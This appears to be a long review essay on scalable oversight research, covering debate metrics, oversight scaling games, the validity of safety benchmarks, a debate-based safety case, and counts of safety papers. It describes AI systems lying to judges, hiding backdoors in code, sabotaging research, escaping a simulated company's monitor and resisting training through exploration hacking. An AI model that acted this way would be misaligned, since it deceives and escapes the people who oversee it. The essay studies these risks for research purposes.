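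The group discussion, with 93 of 100 answers correct, is the right choice for someone who only wants correct answers. But the judge took no part in it, so that score doesn't show whether oversight works. The researchers know which seven answers are wrong because they have an answer key. A supervisor without one would see 100 unanimous answers and be no better than before at finding the wrong ones.

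The score of 75 is relevant to oversight because the judge knew less than the debaters and still reached 15 more correct verdicts than without them. A judge who simply accepted the strong model's answers would do better, with 90 correct, but only if the model were honest. If it lied on 40 of the 90 questions it could answer, that judge would be right only 50 times. In a debate, the judge always hears an opponent argue for the other answer.

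A judge's score of 75 out of 100 means different things depending on what the debaters were trying to do. If both defended the answer they believed, the judge has only shown an ability to sort out honest mistakes. If the researchers told one debater to defend a wrong answer, the judge has resisted a model that lies on request. Neither setup tests a debater that chooses when to lie, holds back evidence or cooperates with its opponent. A deceptive system that could predict which 25 questions the judge would get wrong might lie only on those, and the judge would miss every lie while still scoring 75.

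PGR instead measures how much of the gap between the judge's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling the model closes. Suppose the judge alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a strong model trained on those verdicts gets 84 right, where correct labels would have brought it to 90. The model has closed 24 of the 30 points, so its PGR is 0.8. The judge's own accuracy is still 60%, so when the model disagrees with the judge, the judge cannot tell whether the model is correcting a mistake or lying.

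### Does lying pay?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem with judge accuracy using a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be right equally often. OpenTrust would therefore beat many debates with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

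Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), compares what a model gains by arguing for the truth with what it gains by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log *t* − log *f*

Here *t* is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and *f* is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive ASD means that a model does better by being honest than by lying. Under OpenTrust the judge believes the model whether it is honest or lying, so both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

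When two debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is telling the truth. In that case *t* and *f* do add up to 1, and the ASD contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the right answer. The ASD is therefore more useful for comparing debate with other procedures than for evaluating debate itself. Unlike judge accuracy under consultancy, it does not depend on how often the consultant lies.

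Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 problems from GSM8K, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 made the arguments, in some runs with a calculator that the judge lacked. The table uses a version of the ASD based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2 and avoids infinite values when a judge gives an answer zero probability.

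| Procedure | ASD |
|---|---|
| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| One argument for one answer, no questions | 1.23 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over a judge with no help was modest. When the scores are converted back into probabilities, the judge gave the right answer an average of about 0.81 alone and 0.85 to 0.86 after a simultaneous debate. More turns made no significant difference, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this may be because the problems were simple.

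The low score for consultancy is more surprising, since asking questions should help a judge. The researchers infer that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed. They told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The models that gave a single argument instead received the debaters' prompt, which led them to expect an opponent.

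All the lies in this experiment came from models that were following instructions. The ASD is also an average, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that one piece of vulnerable code might be enough for a system to copy itself out of its developer's control. They suggest that future work look at a procedure's lowest ASD as well as its mean.

### Games against a stronger opponent

A result with today's judge and today's debaters leaves open what happens as the gap between them widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a Guard and a usually stronger opponent, Houdini, that tries to get past it. They give both players Elo ratings, as in chess, and calculate the Guard's chance of winning as

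*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *H* and *G* are Houdini's and the Guard's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini 400 points ahead leaves it about 9%. Each model also has a general rating, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. By having many pairs of models play, they estimated how fast skill in each game rises with general ability.

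They then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the separate chances:

*p*(total) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Adding intermediate models makes each step of oversight easier but also adds another step that can fail. Suppose that skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. Direct oversight by the Guard then succeeds 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps has a 43% chance of success, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each of the three steps has a 55% chance, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

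The table shows the estimated success rate in each game when the final system is 400 general points ahead of the first Guard and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | How the Guard wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer notices a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
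| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other games' but barely better than guessing. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful against them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, Houdini gained more from general ability than the Guard did. Stronger models gained mostly by writing faulty programs that still passed the ordinary tests. Among backdoors that worked, reviewers found those written by strong models no harder to spot than those written by weak ones.

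Unlike answer accuracy, these win rates come from games in which one side's goal is to make supervision fail. But the models play that side because they are prompted to, and Engels and colleagues left out debaters who cooperate against the judge. The estimates for chains of supervision also assume that each step is independent and that the fitted trends continue. In practice, a mistake in one system could easily affect how well it supervises the next.

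### Safety scores and general ability

Most of the questions in oversight experiments come from general tests of reading, mathematics or science. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. Their title is their name for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put every benchmark on the same scale.
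2. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.
3. They compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 100% if the two orders are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other.

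On every benchmark, a higher score counts as safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social stereotypes | −37.3% |
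| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including QuALITY and GPQA, the two that Ren and colleagues chose to represent scalable oversight. In their paper, published in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, they concluded that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general ability. They also observed that people increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores.

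The correlations do not fully support this conclusion. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answer QuALITY questions, whereas the debate experiments use those questions to measure the judge's accuracy. If researchers change only the procedure and keep the same judge and debaters, a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that norms such as holding the model constant are weak because later researchers tend to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. Their criticism applies most directly to papers that describe a method as oversight but report only better final answers.

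The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their own summary of the work, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that correlations may change, and mention that TruthfulQA appeared less tied to scale among weaker models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Safety, or Just Capability?* using R-Judge, a test of whether models can judge if records of an AI agent's behavior are safe. The correlation between MMLU scores and the ability to recognize harmless records was 0.85 among the first nine models they tested and 0.16 among 20.

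Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that greater model capability alone will not solve. This advice is sensible for problems like factual mistakes but works less well for oversight, because when a system scores higher on QuALITY, the gap between its ability and its supervisor's may also be wider.

R-Judge's main score for judging, F1, can also mislead. It combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with the share of the records it flags that are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a judge that labels every record unsafe would score 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models they compared scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

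Tests of the same safety concept also often rank models quite differently, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a measure of bias, were closer to those from tests of reasoning than to those from other tests of bias. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a model whose refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58%, depending on the benchmark used to test for excessive refusal. Desai and colleagues caution that such differences need not make a benchmark invalid, since two tests may define the same word in different but reasonable ways. But a method's success on one benchmark is weak evidence for a broad claim about safety.

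### Averages and rare failures

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used ideas from engineering to review 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified 170 as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Only two looked for unforeseen kinds of failure. For 166 benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Just 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

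A pass rate doesn't measure how often the dangerous situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, but the sexual requests were about 40 times as common. The formula implies that about 7 in 100,000 conversations would involve a hateful request that the model accepts, and about 9 in 1,000 a sexual one. (The paper gives 1.2 in 1,000 for the second figure, which does not follow from its own numbers.) Judge accuracy is similarly incomplete, because a judge who approves 10% of wrong answers may be missing harmless slips or the few answers that could do serious damage.

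*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) centers on the difference between average-case and worst-case evidence. Ordinary AI research tries to raise average performance, whereas safety research has to show that certain failures will not happen, even when a user or the system itself is trying to cause them. Navaie argues that a 99.9% success rate is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

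Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a procedure passes 100 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system does not behave differently when it detects a test.

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie also began to count how often such papers provide stronger evidence. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results (95% confidence interval 17% to 69%), nine had a substantive discussion of limitations, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and Navaie coded them alone. The choice of papers also largely determined how many reported worst-case or adversarial results, because three of the four were about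 red-teaming or safety evaluation and the other was about robustness, where adversarial tests are the subject of the research. None of the four papers on RLHF reported such results. Navaie treats the numbers as indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

### What a debate safety case would need

An average can be good enough where a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours, and then the developers reset everything. The argument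 rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate, to the point where neither side could do much better with a different strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. With so few errors, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only experiments that train debaters can provide evidence for the first claim, and there are few of them, including the self-play study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael and the 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. They show that training can make debaters more useful to a judge, but they cannot show that it has found the best strategies. A model might deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues write that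 nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One test they suggest is to stop training one debater, Alice, keep training the other, Bob, against it, and see whether Alice's reward falls. If the reward barely changes, Alice was probably not avoiding winning arguments. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes 14-billion-parameter models that resist training in this way, but the researchers had trained them to do so. It is still unclear when this behavior would arise on its own.

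Most of the published work bears on the second claim, which has two parts. The first is that a debate gives nearly the same answer as a much longer process in which the debaters pursue every argument and counter-argument and people judge each one. The support for this part is mathematical. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate between a prover and an estimator, an honest estimator can win on average even if the prover's argument is unstable and hides its flaw. The second part is that the longer process would reach the truth, which depends partly on whether people judge well. The experiments with human and model judges bear on this part, as do studies of advice without an opponent, such as *Confirmation bias* (2025).

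These experiments cover a small part of what the claim requires. Buhl and colleagues point out that most had used QuALITY and simple debates that did not split a question into many levels. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out during training, but a bias they share would not, and experiments can detect such a bias only where researchers know the right answer. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks valid to the person checking it. The arguments also have to be stable enough to survive small errors. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that they are. The later proofs do not establish how many real research questions meet this condition.

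Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so answer accuracy can support their argument. It counts as evidence when a judge's verdicts trained the system and the researchers used the answer key only for the final test, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did. Accuracy from multi-agent debate supports none of the four claims, because no weaker judge decides the outcome and no model learns from the verdict.

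The third claim has almost no experimental support. It requires a system that stays in training while it is in use, with frequent updates and with debates about its answers and actions, but benchmark studies usually test a fixed model once. Buhl and colleagues consider the reasoning behind this claim straightforward, but a developer would still have to show that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.

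For the fourth claim, the developer has to estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and at most 0.1% of them are bad. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions, about one per run is too few. If it takes only one, each run has up to a 63% chance of including at least one, assuming that errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues allow for deliberate errors by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible, but they also assume that separate runs do not work together. Games such as Backdoor Code roughly measure how well a reviewer notices sabotage, but not how much sabotage a real laboratory could tolerate.

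Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also applies only where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim is false, and retraining the system afterwards would be too late. They suggest holding debates about possible actions before the system takes any of them, which might make the third claim hold but would only partly fix the problem with the fourth.

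## How common is the safety motive in the published papers?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how common the safety motive is, or studied why papers cite the original proposals for debate, amplification or weak-to-strong generalization. Several researchers have counted papers about AI safety, and others have sorted the ways NLP researchers use the word "alignment". The safety counts show that roughly one in 600 papers at the main conferences focuses on scalable oversight as a safety topic.

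### Safety papers at ten conferences

That figure comes from Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*. They examined whether safety research addresses racism against Black people, and found that none of the safety papers they identified named Black communities. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three of the conferences were in NLP (14,605 papers), four in machine learning and three in AI ethics.

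One model assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. For the safety and ethics papers, a second model rated whether that concern was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 2,182 of 3,172 safety papers. Their yearly number grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The largest topics were interpretability, the study of how models work inside (761 papers); red-teaming, the search for ways to make them misbehave (422); and alignment training (398). Scalable oversight was the main topic of 113 papers.

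Silva and Oduro defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper that uses debate only to get more mathematics problems right would fall under general machine learning, so it would not be among the 113. We therefore can't calculate from this count alone what share of papers on debate or weak-to-strong generalization have a safety purpose. We would also need to know how many papers on these topics are among the roughly 61,000 that the first model placed outside safety and ethics. There are probably many, since one review of multi-agent debate covers 141 studies, though some of those may have been published elsewhere.

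The count also leaves out workshops and the *Findings* volumes of the NLP conferences, so it excludes the two early debate experiments by Parrish and colleagues and the weak-to-strong reasoning paper by Yang, Ma and Liu.

Silva and Oduro do not give a separate safety figure for NLP, but their totals allow an estimate for safety and ethics combined. The NLP and machine learning conferences together published 2,119 safety papers and about 2,781 ethics papers. The machine learning conferences published 3,307 of these, which leaves about 1,593 for NLP, or 11% of its papers, compared with 6% in machine learning. Ethics may account for much of the difference, because research on social bias in language models usually counted as ethics.

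The rating of how central safety was to a paper is the closest that any of these studies comes to measuring motive. It was also the least reliable of the study's main labels. When Silva and Oduro repeated the rating with a different model, the two agreed on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note for 85% of papers. But most papers passed this test, so two raters could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

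κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The reported kappa of 0.46 implies a chance agreement of about 72%: (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. The models reached 0.89 on whether a paper was about safety or ethics. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79 for the first rating. Still, the models agreed more on a paper's topic than on how much the topic mattered to it.

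### How the definition changes the count

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition of safety that includes making systems robust and reliable. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshop papers, for terms from a prepared list. They then used a language model to select the matching papers whose main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442. Of the 52,604 NLP papers, 2,156 (4%) remained, again with safety and ethics combined.

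The list of safety terms includes "scalable oversight" and "process supervision", but not "debate", "amplification" or "weak-to-strong". The collection therefore includes papers on these three methods only if their titles or abstracts also use a listed term, such as "human feedback". This may be one reason the NLP share is lower than in the other study despite the broader definition.

Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on papers that appeared in both collections. The classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics. Of the 1,882 papers they had called safety, only 27% were also safety under the narrower definition, while 31% were about reliability and 32% were general machine learning. The broader definition therefore counts almost four times as many of these papers as safety research.

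Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who writes with whom. Among 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. The fields are less separate than these figures suggest, because the work of 51% of the authors mixed terms from both. They also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% after the researchers shuffled the field labels at random.

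This is a divide between safety and ethics. We can learn little from it about whether the people who proposed debate for oversight work with the people who use it to raise benchmark scores, because the filters would have removed many of the second group. A similar analysis of everyone who publishes on debate could show whether the two groups collaborate.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used motive to decide which papers to include. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. All 383 papers in their review therefore have some kind of safety motive. The most common of eight categories of concern was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behavior by AI systems, which included arguments about the dangers of superintelligence. Gyevnar and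 Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the effort to prevent human extinction.

The review used 11 influential papers, including the 2018 debate proposal, to find others. It grouped the proposal with reinforcement learning methods that use human oversight or feedback. But the review covers little of the later work on oversight. The search ended on November 1, 2023, weeks before OpenAI published its weak-to-strong paper, and left out most preprints and all online forums. The search terms "safe", "robust" and "align" also favored work on noisy data, where "robust" is a standard technical word. The review gives no figure for NLP conferences.

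Two other counts also depend on how the categories are defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) groups safety with reliability and finds that they account for 14% of academic papers on generative AI and 20% of corporate ones from January 2020 to March 2025. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts safety papers by the kind of remedy they propose, and scalable oversight appears 29 times, compared with 217 for generalization to unfamiliar data.

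### What NLP papers mean by "alignment"

Counting papers about "alignment" instead would not solve the problem, because NLP researchers use the word for many different goals. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers. Automatic filters reduced these to 790. Three people then read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of these, 281 dealt with text and with socially desirable behavior. The table groups them by what "alignment" meant in each paper.

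| Meaning of alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Training models on people's preferences | 75 |
| Matching values, moral judgments or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety rules, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 25 |
| Carrying training or good behavior over to other languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

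None of these groups is about supervising systems that people cannot check. In the safety group, the danger usually comes from a user who tries to trick the model into giving a harmful answer. The researchers generally know which answer is right, whereas in scalable oversight the supervisor does not.

Oversight is absent partly because of how Dönmez and Falenska chose the papers. An abstract had to match at least two keywords from a short list that included "value", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences". The last step removed 216 papers on alignment, which could easily have included technical work on oversight. Many abstracts also leave their goal unclear. When the readers noted what model behavior each paper was meant to produce, the most common label was "underspecified".

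In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers chosen from 34,213 in NLP, machine learning and human-computer interaction. They first had to exclude research in which "alignment" has nothing to do with human goals, such as entity alignment, which matches records of the same thing in different databases, and cross-lingual alignment, which matches words or meanings across languages. In the remaining literature, writers often used "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. The difference can matter, because a system may follow instructions exactly and still not do what the person wanted.

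Shen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the main challenges for alignment. They describe it as reducing the time and effort of supervision and as helping the supervisors, which combines the two meanings the term has had since 2016. They also found that most studies of people collaborating with AI assumed that the AI was the less capable partner. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are meant for the opposite case. However, the review excluded studies without people, so it would leave out most multi-agent debate and weak-to-strong experiments.

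Some papers, including the study of deceptive students by Yang, Shen and colleagues, still use "superalignment" as OpenAI did, for systems far beyond human ability. Others use it more loosely, such as *Vision Superalignment*, a 2024 paper on weak-to-strong generalization in image models that Engels and colleagues cite. No one seems to have counted how often each use occurs.

### Why a topic does not reveal a motive

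Counting safety-motivated papers by topic would miss a researcher who worries about superhuman AI but writes an abstract entirely about benchmark accuracy, perhaps because reviewers will judge the paper on it. It could also wrongly include a researcher who has no particular interest in superhuman AI but opens with it because other papers on the method do.

What an abstract omits is especially poor evidence of what its authors care about. Silva and Oduro found no description of any harm in 37% of the safety papers. Only 5% of the papers on scalable oversight mentioned harm to people or social groups, although this measure did not count catastrophic risk on its own. The lack of such a mention in the other 95% does not show that their authors don't care whether AI hurts anyone.

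The category "scalable oversight" does not establish a paper's motive either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) places it under research on preventing harm from current AI systems, while Carro and colleagues define it as supervising systems more intelligent than humans. Two papers could share the label and address different problems.

### How to find out

A better study would involve reading the papers and recording the reasons they give. It could follow the method of Navaie's planned survey of alignment research, which has a protocol registered in advance, a random sample from each of several research areas, a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, a rule about what evidence to use, and two coders.

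The sample could start with every paper that cites the 2018 debate proposal, the 2018 amplification paper or OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong paper. Researchers would group these by cited work, type of venue and year, then choose papers at random from each group. They would also need a second sample of papers that use the methods, whatever they cite. Otherwise they would miss the paper by Liang and colleagues, who had models debate but did not cite the 2018 proposal.

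The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of the sampled papers state an oversight purpose. With 30 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 17% to 48%. It narrows to 22–40% with 100 papers and 25–35% with 300. Comparing NLP with machine learning conferences would require a sample this large from each.

For every paper, the coders would read the abstract, introduction and conclusion, along with each passage that cites one of the three original works. They would copy out the sentence that supports their decision, so that others could check it. The main task is to separate a passing citation from a stated purpose:

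| Code | When it applies | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing citation | The original work appears only as background | Yong and colleagues, on shopping recommendations |
| Comparison | The paper explains how its method resembles or differs from the original | Du and colleagues, on multi-agent debate |
| Borrowed method | The paper adapts the procedure or the measure for another goal | Yuan and colleagues, on cheaper reasoning |
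| Stated purpose | The paper says it aims to help people supervise systems they cannot check | Carro and colleagues, on human and model judges |

A paper can fit more than one row, so the coders should record all that apply. They should also record separately whether the experiment has a weaker supervisor and what counts as success. Otherwise they would misread papers like Yang, Ma and Liu's, which begins by discussing superhuman models but measures mathematics scores.

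Some papers would need a full reading to determine their motive. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, for example, cites the debate proposal and OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, but also problems from a school mathematics competition. These citations fit either a study of supervision that uses mathematics as a convenient test or a study that aims to improve performance in mathematics.

Two people should code every paper independently, ideally one from NLP and one from safety research, since they may understand the same phrase differently. They should not see the authors' names or employers, because a coder who knows that a paper comes from a safety team may read a safety motive into it. They should report kappa for each code, because raw agreement, such as the 78% between Shen and colleagues' two coders, includes agreement by chance. If the two people agreed well enough, a language model could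 code the remaining papers, with people checking a random sample.

Even this would measure only the motives that authors wrote down. A researcher could also run a short survey of the same authors, asking why they chose the problem and whether they removed any discussion of safety before publication. Their memories might be unreliable, especially if the topic had since become more fashionable. But comparing their answers with the codes would give some idea of how often papers that never mention safety were written by people who had it in mind.

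## Why did the purpose change?

No one seems to have asked the researchers who took up debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization why they used these ideas for a different purpose, so any explanation has to rely on what they wrote and cited, how they designed their experiments, and what surveys of the field have found. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
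|---|---|
| Incentives | Researchers keep the parts of a method that are cheap or raise scores and drop the rest, even if they share the original concern |
| Separate origin | The later papers build on other work and would probably exist without the safety proposals |
| Deliberate translation | Safety researchers present their problems to others in more familiar terms, and those others follow their lead |
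| Distance or disagreement | NLP researchers do not know the original reason, or know it and reject it |

### Benchmark scores and the cost of judges

Many NLP researchers dislike their field's reliance on benchmarks. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked researchers for their opinions and for a guess at how many others shared them. Of those who took a side, 88% thought the field focused too much on improving benchmark scores, but the average guess was only 65%. Two thirds thought most published NLP research had dubious scientific value.

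One would expect this if researchers pursue scores because reviewers reward them, but the survey had no questions about reviewers. It mentions only a hypothetical early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because they fear it would be hard to get past review.

Better evidence about the cost of human judges comes from Samuel Bowman's talk at an alignment workshop, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. For the experiment with human debaters and judges, students came in for several hours a week over several months, and the judges were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of the questions. A later project at Anthropic had the same purpose but was cheaper, because researchers replaced the human judge with a version of Claude 2 that they had trained on the right answers. Each side wrote one long argument instead of taking turns. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's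 accuracy. The debaters also gained about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an untrained debater about 64% of the time.

Automated metrics are also normal in safety research. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on them, so researchers who use them have not necessarily given up the original aim.

Researchers' wish for high scores is a better explanation than cost for why multi-agent debate usually has no weaker judge, since a small language model can judge very cheaply. In the translation experiment by Liang and colleagues, strong debaters did better with a strong judge than with a weak one. Someone who wants the best translation has no reason to keep the weaker judge, although oversight debate makes no sense without one. In weak-to-strong generalization, by contrast, the weak supervisor helps make the method cheap, and later researchers kept it.

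Incentives are a weaker explanation for why so many papers leave out the original reason, since a sentence about superhuman AI takes little effort to write. Funding might encourage researchers to add one. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Such funding could be one reason some weak-to-strong papers open with superalignment and then report mathematics scores, but nobody has tested this.

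### Ideas with other roots

If the later methods have other roots, then in many cases researchers used the same word for something else rather than changing the purpose of an oversight method. Du and colleagues took inspiration from *The Society of Mind*, Liang and colleagues did not cite the 2018 debate proposal, and NLP researchers had been splitting questions into parts since the early 1970s.

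Two groups developed versions of multi-agent debate at about the same time, five years after the original debate proposal. This probably happened because new chat models could read and criticize another model's answer, which made such experiments easy to try.

A citation does not prove that a method came from an earlier proposal, because researchers often add related work after they have designed a method. Du and colleagues' citation of the 2018 debate proposal is therefore weak evidence that their method came from it. A borrowed procedure or a shared researcher is stronger evidence. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked on both the debate proposal and process supervision. Later weak-to-strong papers use OpenAI's set-up and measure of success, and some use its code. Many of their techniques come from older research on unreliable labels, but that research does not explain the set-up.

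### Bowman's case to NLP researchers

Some safety researchers wanted the NLP community to work on their problems and tried to explain those problems in NLP terms. If this caused the change of purpose, we would expect texts for NLP readers to emphasize the danger of superhuman AI less than texts for safety readers do, and later NLP papers to repeat the milder reasons for the work. Bowman has addressed both audiences, so we can compare what he told each.

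*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) begins by arguing that NLP researchers often describe current models as weaker than they are, for instance by citing the failures of old ones. In 2017, two researchers showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool the best reading comprehension systems, which scored 39 on the altered passages. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but papers published after that still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 NLP conference that analyzed the behavior of language models, and none of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

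Bowman then turns to present harms. A company that sees its system working well will not believe a researcher who says the system understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that the system is biased. Bowman discusses more capable systems only after this, arguing that people cannot prepare for them if they underestimate current ones.

NLP papers rarely discuss the worries about catastrophe, so a separate section introduces them. Organizations that build very capable AI could become too powerful for anyone to hold to account. A system could learn a slightly wrong objective, or seek money and computing power because these help with almost any objective. Developers might not notice such flaws in models whose workings they cannot interpret.

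Bowman does not ask readers to accept these arguments and calls none of them conclusive, but NLP researchers have a reason to engage with the subject whether or not the worries are justified. If the worries are justified, the field should do more work on interpretability, control and evaluation. If they are mistaken, showing this could free money for other work and would make regulators less likely to stifle useful technology. Bowman thanks Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the people behind the 2018 proposals, for conversations that helped develop the paper.

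The paper therefore introduces the safety motive gradually but does not hide it. Bowman gave much the same reason to a safety organization, the Future of Life Institute, whose profile *Samuel Bowman* warns that companies will use AI in higher-stakes settings without conclusive evidence that it is robust, which could lead to "potentially catastrophic accidents". Bowman's university website has a draft of *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* and a post that urges NLP researchers to engage with AI safety and calls the possible harm catastrophic.

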